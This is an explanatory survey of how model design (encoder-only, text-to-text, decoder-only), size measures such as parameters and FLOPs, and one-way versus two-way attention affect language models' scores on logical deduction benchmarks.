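# Size and architecture effects on logical reasoning in encoder-only, text-to-text and decoder-only language models

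## The three kinds of language model and how logical reasoning is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Nearly all language models in use since 2018 are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, and they come in three designs. An encoder-only model, such as Google's BERT, reads a whole text at once and normally returns a label or fills in a blank. A text-to-text model, such as Google's T5, joins an encoder that reads the input to a decoder that writes the answer (hence its other name, encoder-decoder). A decoder-only model, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT series, uses a single stack of layers to read the input and write the answer. Researchers have tested all three on logical reasoning, which means working out what follows from given statements. The scores are hard to compare because models that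 differ in design usually differ in many other ways, including size, which researchers count in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

In a typical comparison, *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the same logic problems to a BERT with 110 million parameters and a Llama with 70 billion. The BERT scored higher, but the two models had too little in common for this to show that encoders are better at logic. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the smaller model learned. The larger model is a Llama 2, judging by its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the next generation, gives the amount of text used to train Llama 2.

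| | BERT-base | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Design | encoder-only | decoder-only |
| Parameters | 110 million | 70 billion |
| Attention | two-way | one-way |
| General training task | fill in blanked-out words; judge whether one passage follows another | predict the next word |
| General training text | 3.3 billion words | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Training on the logic problems | 1,001 examples | none; 8 solved examples in the input |
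| Form of the answer | one of three fixed labels | free text |

Any row could account for the gap, alone or with others. A confound is a second difference between two models that could explain a gap attributed to the first difference, and this comparison has many. Other comparisons have the same problem. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) trained two small models, one encoder-only and one text-to-text, on about 12,000 of their questions, but gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama only three solved examples or none.

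### Tokens, layers and the attention mask

Software first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT, 32,000 for T5). Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base). The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in BERT-base, 24 in BERT-large). In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, then a small network transforms each token's vector separately.

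Attention is in essence a weighted average. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, write the output at position *i* as

y_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

where x_j is the vector that enters at position *j* and w_ij is the weight that position *i* gives it. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so they change with every text. The attention mask is a fixed pattern that forces some of these weights to zero. With two-way attention the mask blocks nothing, and every token can draw on every other. With one-way attention w_ij is zero whenever *j* is greater than *i*, so a token can draw only on itself and on what came before. A prefix mask combines them, with two-way attention over the input and one-way attention over whatever follows.

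In the text "Batman is kind. Batman is generous.", a one-way mask allows the vector for "generous" to include information from "kind", but the vector for "kind" cannot include information from "generous", however many layers the model has.

This restriction comes from training. A model that learns by predicting the next token would learn nothing if it could look at that token. Two-way attention needs a different training task, so Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and trained BERT to recover them. Because the attention mask and the training task usually go together, their effects are hard to separate, but they can be varied independently. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) starts from Gemma, a Google model pretrained with one-way attention, and compares one-way and two-way attention during later training.

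### One problem, three ways to an answer

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) gives an example problem small enough to follow by hand. Its two facts are that Batman is kind and that Batman is generous. Its two rules are that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and that anyone helpful is friendly. The query is whether Batman is friendly, and the answer is yes.

An encoder-only model receives all of this as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the rules and the query. In every layer, each token can draw on the whole sequence. After the last layer, a classification head (a small added layer) converts the front marker's vector into a score for each possible label. For BERT-base and two labels, the simplest such head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) instead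 used a single output number, which counts as true if it is above zero and false otherwise. The model generates no text and can only return one of the predefined labels.

In a text-to-text model, the encoder also processes the facts, rules and query with two-way attention, but the decoder then produces the word "True" as text. Each answer token can draw on the entire encoded input and on the answer tokens before it, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes for T5. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) had T5 write a proof as well. In the Batman example, the proof would apply the first rule to the two facts and the second rule to the result. In their single-pass version, the answer comes before the proof and the decoder can attend only to earlier tokens, so the proof cannot help with the answer.

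A decoder-only model has no separate encoder. It receives the facts, the rules, the query and perhaps the word "Answer:", and continues the text one token at a time. If the query comes last, the vectors for the facts and rules contain no information about it, and only the positions from the query onwards can combine it with the facts and rules. The model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, such as "Batman is kind and generous, so he is helpful". Later tokens can draw on this written reasoning, which is often called chain of thought.

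Studies can also differ in how they score free-text output. Raffel and colleagues counted any output outside the permitted labels as wrong, giving "hamburger" as an example. Roy and colleagues retried a failed call up to five times and, if it still failed, entered a 0, which is also the code for "cannot be proved" in their data.

These designs can overlap. A decoder-only model with a prefix mask processes the input with two-way attention and then outputs a label. Raffel and colleagues point out that on classification tasks this is very close to what BERT does.

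### Pretraining, tuning and prompting

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from unlabelled text. The task may be masked language modelling (fill in blanks), causal language modelling (predict every next token) or prefix language modelling (continue a text whose first part is given). The amount of text varies greatly between models. BERT processed about 137 billion tokens by Raffel and colleagues' count, going over its 3.3 billion words many times, while the Llama 3 models had a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

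Instruction tuning is further training on many different tasks, phrased as instructions with answers. FLAN, a widely used collection, contains more than 1,800 tasks. Commercial developers usually add training on human preferences. For Llama 3, for example, Meta alternated between training on instruction data and training on comparisons between answers.

For the BERT result, fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task being tested. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. The term can be confusing because Meta, in its Llama 3 paper, also calls its instruction-tuned models "finetuned", although such models have not necessarily been trained on examples of any particular logic test.

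Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The tester describes the task in the input, with either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). Schoelkopf and colleagues used eight, partly because one of the GPT models they tested could not fit more in its input. Eight examples in a prompt and a thousand in training give a model very different amounts of help, and readers can't see this difference in a table that lists both results under "accuracy".

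### Deduction, proof depth and plausibility

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Many tests restrict themselves to a simple form of rule, the definite clause, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, define as

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B

that is, if all the conditions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then B holds. A fact is a clause with no conditions. A statement is provable if it is a given fact, or if some rule concludes it and every condition of that rule is itself provable.

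Proof depth is the number of deduction steps a problem needs, counted along the longest chain in the shallowest available proof. "Batman is kind" has depth 0, since it only needs looking up. "Batman is helpful" has depth 1 and "Batman is friendly" depth 2. Statements that cannot be proved have a depth too. If we delete the fact that Batman is generous, a search for a proof of "friendly" goes back through two rules before it fails, so the depth is again 2. (Where several proofs could be attempted, Zhang and colleagues take the point at which each one first fails, and count the deepest of these.)

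The correct answer when no proof exists depends on convention. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the premises do not prove is false. Under the open-world assumption, an unproven statement is false only if the premises rule it out, and otherwise it is "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues built versions of their problems for both assumptions.

The validity of an argument does not depend on whether its statements are likely. Clark and colleagues include a problem in which a rabbit eats a bald eagle and is therefore furry, a conclusion that follows from the problem's rules even though the scenario is unrealistic. They contrast such strict deduction with looser tests, in which a system should infer whatever a person typically would, even if that involves background knowledge and unsound steps. Junias and Pacheco's questions are of the looser kind, although their title uses the word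 "logical". One question asks where Sammy might go to be among people and offers pairs such as "local events AND social venues". The AND means that both answers are plausible, which a model can judge only from knowledge of the world. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

### The main kinds of test and what guessing scores

Synthetic rule problems are the closest to pure deduction. A program generates facts and rules, computes the correct answers and puts everything into stock English sentences, so researchers can set the proof depth exactly (up to 5 for Clark and colleagues, up to 6 for Zhang and colleagues). Guessing scores 50% when true and false answers are balanced, and 33% when "unknown" is a third, equally common answer. A model can sometimes score higher without reasoning, because problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In one of Zhang and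 colleagues' datasets, most queries are true once there are more than 40 rules, so a model could beat 50% by counting the rules. This is one reason researchers use out-of-distribution tests, in which the problems are generated differently from the training problems but follow the same rules of logic.

Expert-written first-order logic problems test deduction in more natural language and with a richer logic, including "all", "or" and "not". FOLIO has 1,430 conclusions to judge as true, false or unknown, with answers checked by a logic engine. Random guessing scores 33.3%, but always answering "true" scores 38.5%, because 87 of the 226 test conclusions are true. The higher figure is therefore the more sensible baseline. With only 226 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

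Logic puzzles test the ability to satisfy many constraints at once, often by trying an assumption and withdrawing it. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which the solver must assign attributes such as names, drinks and hobbies to a row of houses. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six and six. The main score counts only fully correct grids. The set has 40 puzzles of each of 25 sizes, so filling in random permitted grids without using the clues would solve about 2% of them, almost all puzzles with two houses. The secondary score counts single cells, and the same guessing would get one cell in N right on average.

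Mixed suites such as BIG-Bench Hard cover many kinds of reasoning, and only some of their tasks are logical, so a change in the overall score may have nothing to do with deduction. Schoelkopf and colleagues note that even the logical deduction portion of BIG-Bench, the parent collection, requires common sense. Mixed suites also have no single natural guessing score, because guessing yields 50% on a two-option task and 20% on a five-option task.

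### From encoders to decoders, and what a fair comparison needs

Early tests of deduction in transformers mostly used encoders, which dominated the field at the time. Developers later moved to decoder-only models. *SEQ VS SEQ* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) attributes the move to how easily decoders generate text. It adds that encoders are still heavily used for classification and search, with 90 million downloads of BERT-base alone from one model library in March 2025. *ENCODER-DECODER OR DECODER-ONLY?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the success of the GPT models caused the parallel decline of text-to-text models, and that nobody had shown the older design to be incapable.

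Outsiders often cannot tell which architecture the leading models of 2026 use, because their makers do not disclose it. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions. Roy and colleagues, for example, treat any undocumented model as decoder-only, which is a reasonable guess. Model sizes are often missing too, as they were for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the FOLIO results. Scores from such models show what current systems can do, but they are poor evidence of whether architecture or size is responsible for the results.

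Better evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers vary one factor and hold the others fixed. In 2018, Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT and nearly the same architecture apart from the attention mask, but the pretraining tasks differed. Weller and colleagues went further and trained pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same layer dimensions and almost the same recipe. One model in each pair uses two-way attention and masked language modelling, while the other uses one-way attention and causal language modelling. This design removes most of the confounds in the BERT and Llama table, but attention and training task still change together.

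Raffel and colleagues separated the two by altering one aspect of a common baseline at a time. They concede that this method can miss interactions. For example, a training task that works best at one model size may not be the best at another. They also left out encoder-only models, which cannot write translations or summaries. Finally, they could not match text-to-text and decoder-only models on both number of parameters and amount of computation, a difficulty that affects every comparison between the two.

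## What it means for two models to be the same size

"Size" usually means the number of parameters, but researchers also compare models by their number of layers and by the computation needed to train and run them. An encoder-only and a decoder-only model with the same layer dimensions can match on all of these at once. A text-to-text model does only about half as much computation as a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters, so any comparison between those two designs depends on which quantity the researchers held equal.

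### Counting parameters

The total parameter count includes the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. Most of the other parameters are in the layers. In a standard layer whose vectors have length *d* (the model's width), attention uses four matrices of *d* × *d* numbers, and the small network after it uses two matrices of *d* × 4*d*. That makes 12*d*² parameters per layer, so a single stack of *L* layers has

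N ≈ 12 L d²

parameters without embeddings. BERT-base, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has about 85 million by this formula. Its 30,000 vocabulary vectors add 23 million, for a total of about 108 million, close to the official 110 million.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured size by the number of parameters excluding embeddings. Models with different numbers of layers then fell on nearly the same curve, whereas prediction error had seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as size when embeddings were included. Other researchers count all parameters, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) does. The choice matters for small models but hardly affects very large ones. Vocabulary matrices make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters in the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language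 Models* (2026), and about a fifth in BERT-base.

### Counting arithmetic operations

When a token passes through a layer, each parameter in the layer's matrices takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Running a single-stack model therefore costs about 2N FLOPs (arithmetic operations) per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. This gives two rules of thumb:

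inference FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × training tokens

For BERT-base, 6 × 85 million × 137 billion tokens is about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the result is about 8.4 × 10²³. Meta's Llama 2 paper gives that token count, but its later Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion. The Llama 2 model has about 640 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but its training took about 12,000 times as much computation.

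The inference rule also works well on logic problems. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) checked it against a detailed count for five open models on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false deduction problems. The two figures agreed to within 10% in every experiment.

Both rules also apply to encoder-only models, because every token passes through every layer regardless of the attention mask. This is why Weller and colleagues could match their encoder-only and decoder-only pairs so closely.

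### Why text-to-text models are different

In a text-to-text model, input tokens pass through the encoder and output tokens through the decoder, so each token meets only about half of the parameters. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes 1,024. The cost of the forward pass is then:

| Model | Reading the input | Writing the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, N parameters | 2 × N × 1,024 | 2 × N × 1,024 | 4,096 N |
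| Text-to-text, N parameters split evenly | 2 × N/2 × 1,024 | 2 × N/2 × 1,024 | 2,048 N |
| Text-to-text, 2N parameters split evenly | 2 × N × 1,024 | 2 × N × 1,024 | 4,096 N |

A decoder-only model of N parameters thus uses about as much compute as a text-to-text model of 2N parameters, and twice as much as a text-to-text model of N. Training triples the compute for both types, so the ratios stay the same. If the text-to-text model's parameters are split evenly between encoder and decoder, the ratios also do not depend on the input and output lengths, so they hold for a logic problem of 300 tokens with a one-word answer. If one stack is larger, the lengths matter.

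Raffel and colleagues express the same relation in layers. A model with L encoder layers and L decoder layers has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with 2L layers, but needs about as much computation as one with L layers. When they timed their models, the L + L model and the L-layer model took nearly the same time per training step.

To get around the problem, they also tried using a single set of parameters for both stacks, which roughly matches a decoder-only model on both parameters and FLOPs. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, sharing parameters lowered the text-to-text score only from 83.3 to 82.8. Halving the number of layers in each stack, which saves as many parameters but also halves the computation, lowered it to 80.9. On these tasks, the amount of computation mattered more than the number of separate parameters. This may not be true of logic problems,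 because GLUE doesn't test deduction.

### What the approximation leaves out

The largest omission for text-to-text models is cross-attention, an extra attention block in each decoder layer that lets output tokens draw on the encoded input. It adds four more *d* × *d* matrices to each decoder layer. *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) counts 28*d*² parameters for one encoder layer plus one decoder layer, against 24*d*² for two decoder-only layers. A model with L encoder layers and L decoder layers therefore has about 2.3 times the parameters of an L-layer decoder-only model, rather than twice as many.

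Cross-attention also adds computation. Two of its matrices process the encoded input once per prompt, and the other two process each output token. In the standard layer above, this raises the computation per output token from 12*d*² to 14*d*² multiplications, or by 17%. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, put the increase at about 10% for their models. Both increases are small compared with the factor of two in the table.

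The rules also leave out the compute used to compare tokens with each other, which involves no parameters but grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this adds a fraction *n*/(12*d*) to the compute per token, where *n* is the number of tokens in the context and *d* is the model's width. At 2,048 tokens, it adds 4% for a model of width 4,096 and 22% for one of width 768. At 32,000 tokens, it adds 65% for the wider model. This term is negligible for most logic problems because they are short, but it can become noticeable when a model writes out long reasoning.

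Whether the length term favors the decoder-only or the encoder-decoder design depends on the software. For 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, a decoder-only layer compares 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, pairs of tokens if the program computes every pair and then blocks the forbidden ones. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes computing every pair first as the usual practice. With the same method, an encoder layer and a decoder layer together compare 3.1 million pairs. If the program skips the blocked pairs, the decoder-only layer compares 2.1 million, fewer than the 2.6 million for the encoder and decoder layers together.

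Finally, the rules account for the vocabulary only crudely. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no computation, but converting the last layer's output into a score for every vocabulary entry takes a full matrix multiplication. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a separate term for this multiplication and warns that leaving it out biases estimates for small models. Such details can affect published conclusions. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three FLOP formulas and got exponents from 0.065 to 0.074 for how fast error falls with computation.

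### Three real pairs

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, matched models on inference compute. They started from Gemma 2 2B, a decoder-only model with 26 layers, copied its parameters into both an encoder and a decoder, and trained the result further. They list 2.0 billion parameters without embeddings for the original and 4.0 billion for the new model, called "2B-2B". The second figure is exactly double the first, so it appears to omit cross-attention, which would add nearly 0.4 billion parameters by the published dimensions. The two models need similar inference FLOPs, consistent with the calculation above.

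This measure favours the text-to-text design, which gets twice the parameters without needing more compute to run. The 2B-2B model also had further pretraining, on up to 2 trillion tokens. To test whether this explained its higher pretraining scores, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens, which closed only part of the gap.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind comparison, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues paired models with about the same number of parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the decoder-only model has 32 layers, while the text-to-text model has 14 encoder layers and 14 decoder layers. The text-to-text total is 28 rather than 32 because cross-attention uses some of the parameters. Each token therefore passes through 32 layers in the decoder-only model and 14 in the text-to-text model. Training the text-to-text model also took only about half the FLOPs.

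The training signal also differed. Both models processed about 1.6 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048. The decoder-only model learned to predict all of them, while the text-to-text model took the first half of each sequence as input and learned to predict only the second half, or about 0.8 trillion tokens. Matching the models on parameters therefore gives the decoder-only model more layers per token, more computation and more training signal.

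Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call it "arguably unfair" to give the text-to-text model twice the parameters, so they plot results for the same trained models against both parameters and training FLOPs. The decoder-only models predict text better at equal parameters, but their lead almost disappears at equal FLOPs.

Wang and colleagues matched the pretraining budget instead. Their decoder-only models have 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, while their text-to-text models have 48 layers and 11 billion parameters, more than twice as many. All of the models processed 168 billion tokens.

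The number of target tokens, by contrast, favours decoder-only models. Causal language modelling trains a model on every token it processes, prefix language modelling on half of them on average, and the masked version that Wang and colleagues used on about 18%. From the same 168 billion tokens, a decoder-only model could learn from 168 billion predictions, and a text-to-text model from about 84 billion with prefix language modelling or 31 billion with masking. Wang and colleagues regard this as an inherent difference in efficiency between the training tasks. That is reasonable when planning a training run, but the difference is a confound when trying to isolate the effect of architecture.

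### Total and active parameters

A model with a single stack can also have more parameters than it uses on each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many versions of the small network, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Memory depends on the total count, and FLOPs depend on the active count. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses the active count in the training formula and adds that routing brings further overhead, such as communication, that FLOPs do not capture.

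Whether DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3.1 405B is the larger model depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Llama has no experts, so every token uses all 405 billion, about eleven times as many as in R1. In McGinness and Baumgartner's logic tests with a plain prompt, R1 processed an average of 1,928 tokens per problem and Llama 216, yet R1 used slightly fewer FLOPs (1.5 × 10¹⁴ against 1.7 × 10¹⁴). With a prompt that taught the models to reason forward from the facts, they scored almost the same (97% and 98.3%), but Llama used about four times as many FLOPs.

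Neither total nor active parameter count is enough to predict reasoning performance. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained a family of 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts and the number of experts used per token. When they added experts while holding active parameters fixed, scores on a trivia test kept rising, but gains on school mathematics problems stopped and sometimes reversed. Mathematics performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and among models with equal training error, those with more active computation did better. These results are a reason to report both counts whenever a ranking includes a mixture-of-experts model, although the tests did not measure deduction.

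### The case for each yardstick

Matching total parameters makes sense when the main constraint is fitting a model into the available memory. It is also easy to check, because developers of open models publish the figure. The objection is that it allows a text-to-text model only half the computation of a decoder-only model. The parameter count also omits some of the memory a model uses. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Block-Based Double Decoders* that a text-to-text model with 8 encoder and 4 decoder layers needs a third as much of this storage as a decoder-only model with 12 layers, because only the decoder layers need it.

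Wang and colleagues argue for matching the training budget because computing time usually limits researchers more than memory does. But a model is trained only once, so the training budget matters little to someone who downloads the finished model. With equal budgets, the text-to-text model also takes up about twice as much memory, and their own study shows that the models can receive very different amounts of training signal.

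Inference FLOPs measure the computation a model performs each time it answers a question. They depend on how much text the model generates, so two models that use the same compute per token can differ greatly in compute per problem. They also depend on caching. In a few-shot test, every prompt may begin with the same solved examples. A decoder-only model can process these once and reuse the result, because later tokens cannot change the vectors of earlier ones. Alexander and colleagues point out that a model with a two-way encoder has to process the examples again for each new question.

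Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, is the most practical measure for many applications. A model can process its input tokens in parallel but has to generate its output one token at a time, so latency depends mostly on the size of the decoder when answers are long. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also built a "9B-2B" model, with a large encoder and a small decoder. It has 10.4 billion parameters, but it took about as long as Gemma 2 2B on mathematics questions processed one at a time. Latency varies with hardware, software and the number of questions processed together, so it is a poor basis for general claims about architecture.

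One could also match the number of layers, which may limit how many deduction steps a model can make in one run. However, it is unclear how to count layers in an encoder-decoder model. With L encoder layers and L decoder layers, each token passes through L layers, but information from the input can pass through all 2L before it affects the answer.

No single measure of size suits every purpose, but knowing which model a measure favors helps in judging a result. If a text-to-text model beats a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters, size is unlikely to be the explanation, because the text-to-text model uses about half the computation. If it wins only when it has twice the parameters, the extra parameters may be the reason.

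| Held equal | Left unmatched | Design favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | FLOPs and layers per token | decoder-only |
| Parameters without embeddings | the same, plus vocabulary size | decoder-only |
| Training FLOPs | memory; number of target tokens | text-to-text on memory, decoder-only on targets |
| Inference FLOPs | memory; training budget; savings from caching | text-to-text, unless prompts share a long opening |
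| Latency | memory; training budget; results vary with hardware | text-to-text with a small decoder, when answers are long |
| Active parameters | total parameters and memory | mixture-of-experts |

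## One-way and two-way attention in deduction

Two models of the same size can differ in which tokens each token can draw on. In principle, a one-way model can often reach the same answers in deduction as a two-way model. Its mask limits where it can store intermediate conclusions, but its final answer can still depend on the whole input. However, the statements behind a conclusion can appear anywhere in a problem and in any order, which may favor two-way attention. In experiments, one-way models do worse when information comes in an awkward order. Letting them reread the input or write out their reasoning recovers part of the loss.

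### The argument for two-way attention

Roy and colleagues give an informal version of the argument before they fine-tune BERT, BART, Flan-T5 and Qwen3 on rule problems. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The answer to a deduction problem depends on several statements scattered over the input.
2. These statements need not come in the order in which a proof uses them, so a rule may appear before the fact it needs.
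3. In a one-way model, the vector for an early rule contains nothing from later text, and the model cannot revise it when the missing fact appears.
4. A one-way model must therefore pass information along from left to right. If the order is bad it has to backtrack, for example through written reasoning.
5. A two-way model updates every statement in the light of all the others in each layer, so it can evaluate the whole problem in a single run.

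The claims about scattered evidence, premise order and early rules are correct. The claim that a one-way model has to pass information along from left to right is weaker, because a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, and in every layer the last token can draw directly on every earlier one. The vector for an early rule may lack information from later text, but later tokens can still use the rule.

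### A worked example

The problem "If B then C. If A then B. A. Is C true?" is in the worst possible order, since each rule comes before the statement it needs. This simplified example treats each sentence as one position and assumes that in each layer, a position can combine what it holds with what one other visible position held a layer earlier. Positions keep their old contents, but the table lists only the newest. "B?" means that the position has reduced the question to whether B is true.

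| Position | Start | Two-way, layer 1 | Two-way, layer 2 | One-way, layer 1 | One-way, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If B then C | B → C | A → C | C | B → C | B → C |
| If A then B | A → B | B | C | A → C | A → C |
| A | A | B | C | B | C |
| Is C true? | C? | B? | yes | B? | yes |

The argument is right that the first rule's position never changes under the one-way mask. At the second rule's position, the model can merge the two rules into "if A then C", but it can't access the fact that A is true. The fact comes after both rules, so the model can derive B at the fact's position in the first layer and C in the second. Meanwhile, at the question's position, it reduces C to B, then finds B at the fact's position. Both models have the answer after two layers.

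Even without relying on the fact's position, the model could find the answer at the question's position in three layers. C needs B, B needs A, and A is a stated fact. This backward search works for any order of the premises, and evidence suggests that transformers can learn it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examined a small model trained to find paths through trees. Parts of its attention found the link leading to the current target and copied that link's starting point. By repeating this in successive layers, a model with L layers could go back up to L − 1 steps in one run.

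However, a one-way model can store a conclusion only at or after the last premise that the conclusion depends on. If the decisive fact comes last, all the conclusions have to fit into the few remaining positions. The table is based on the assumption that these positions have enough room and that the model learns to use them in training.

The order of the links can also increase the number of layers a deduction needs. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) includes a chain with the links 59 → 67, 67 → 74 and 74 → 42. A real layer can fetch information from several positions at once, so if the middle link comes last, its position can join all three links in one layer. If the middle link comes first, the mask hides the other two from it, and the later positions need two layers to do the same. In the trained transformer the paper examined,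 attention followed the expected route when the middle link came last, but the pattern became disorganised when the order changed.

### What each design can compute

A one-way model can fully make up for the mask if it has enough spare positions. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves this in a lemma adapted from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. For any two-way transformer with L layers and an input of N tokens, there is a one-way transformer with L layers that computes exactly the same final vectors if L(N − 1) blank symbols follow the input. Each block of blanks stores the results of one layer of the original model, and the next block can use all of them. For a 12-layer model and a 100-token problem, this construction uses 1,188 blanks. The lemma applies to idealised transformers with fixed numerical precision, and it does not show that training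 would find such a solution.

Without spare positions, the two designs can compute different things. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, studied encoders that predict the next token. Such an encoder starts afresh for every new token and applies two-way attention to the text so far. Its output, like a decoder's, depends only on the text so far, so the two designs are directly comparable. With a single layer they are equivalent, because the last token then draws only on the raw input vectors. For two or more layers and any width, Ewer and colleagues proved two theorems:

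- Some decoder computes a function that no encoder reproduces on every input.
- Some encoder computes a function that no decoder reproduces on every input, provided the decoder adds different position markers to its first two tokens.

Each design can therefore compute some functions that the other cannot, so two-way attention is not strictly more powerful. The theorems have narrow conditions, as the paper acknowledges. They concern exact equality, so one design might still approximate the other's function very closely. They also allow any real-valued vectors as input, whereas language models have a finite vocabulary. The second theorem does not cover decoders without position markers. The theorems also do not show that deduction is one of the functions on which the designs differ.

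Ewer and colleagues also constructed a specific task, Count3, that is easy for encoders and hard for decoders. Given the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the model must count the pairs (i, j) for which

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₙ ≡ 0 (mod n)

and give the count modulo n. If a plausible conjecture about the time and memory this requires is true, a decoder of fixed width needs a number of layers proportional to n, while an encoder needs only a fixed number. In experiments with sequences of 64 numbers, small encoders learned the task almost perfectly and small decoders failed. Two-way attention over the 16 starting numbers barely helped the decoders, since the rest of the sequence remained one-way. A fine-tuned BERT succeeded, whereas Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o struggled after fine-tuning, even with code for the task in the prompt. With written reasoning whose length grows in proportion to n, a decoder could do the task too.

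Count3 is hard for decoders because the whole computation depends on the last number and the length of the sequence, so a decoder cannot compute anything useful at earlier positions. Ewer and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the first number instead of the last, has a fixed modulus, and asks only whether a matching pair exists. On this variant, both architectures got more than 99% of whole sequences right. Deduction from definite clauses seems closer to this variant when the facts come early, because what follows from the premises does not depend on the question. It seems closer to Count3 when the decisive fact comes last.

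Ewer and colleagues' closest test to logical reasoning was CLUTRR, in which a model must infer family relationships from a text. They pretrained an encoder and a decoder on the same web text and fine-tuned both on 10,000 examples. The encoder got 0.5% of the test questions wrong and the decoder 0.9%. This favours two-way attention, but also shows that a one-way model can do such a task nearly perfectly.

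### Shuffled premises

If one-way attention makes deduction harder, the order of the premises should matter. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this on definite-clause problems adapted from those of Zhang and colleagues. Every conclusion was provable, and the model had to write out a fully valid proof. The researchers arranged the same rules in the order of the proof, in reverse, or in one of three orders in between. With 12 rules, all of them needed for the proof, the two stronger models scored as follows:

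| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the proof | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Closer to the proof order | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Unrelated to the proof | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| Closer to the reverse | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Exact reverse | 84.0% | 57.5% |

GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% in proof order to 2% or less in every other order. The most common error was usually inventing a fact. The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes made up the missing fact. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect larger.

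Chen and colleagues suggested that the cause could be either one-way processing or habits learned from training text. The results for PaLM 2-L fit the first explanation, since accuracy fell steadily as the order of the rules moved away from that of the proof. The results for GPT-4-turbo do not fit it well, because the model did better with the rules in reverse order, where every rule comes before the one it depends on, than with an order fairly close to that of the proof. The models also wrote their proofs after reading the whole problem, so every step could draw on every rule. The study included no two-way model for comparison.

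Order effects can have other causes too. People also show them, and *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises prevented some fallacies in most of the language models it tested, as it often does in people. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues trained models on shuffled premises. According to Tao's 2026 study of rule order, this improved reasoning, which suggests that training data is part of the explanation.

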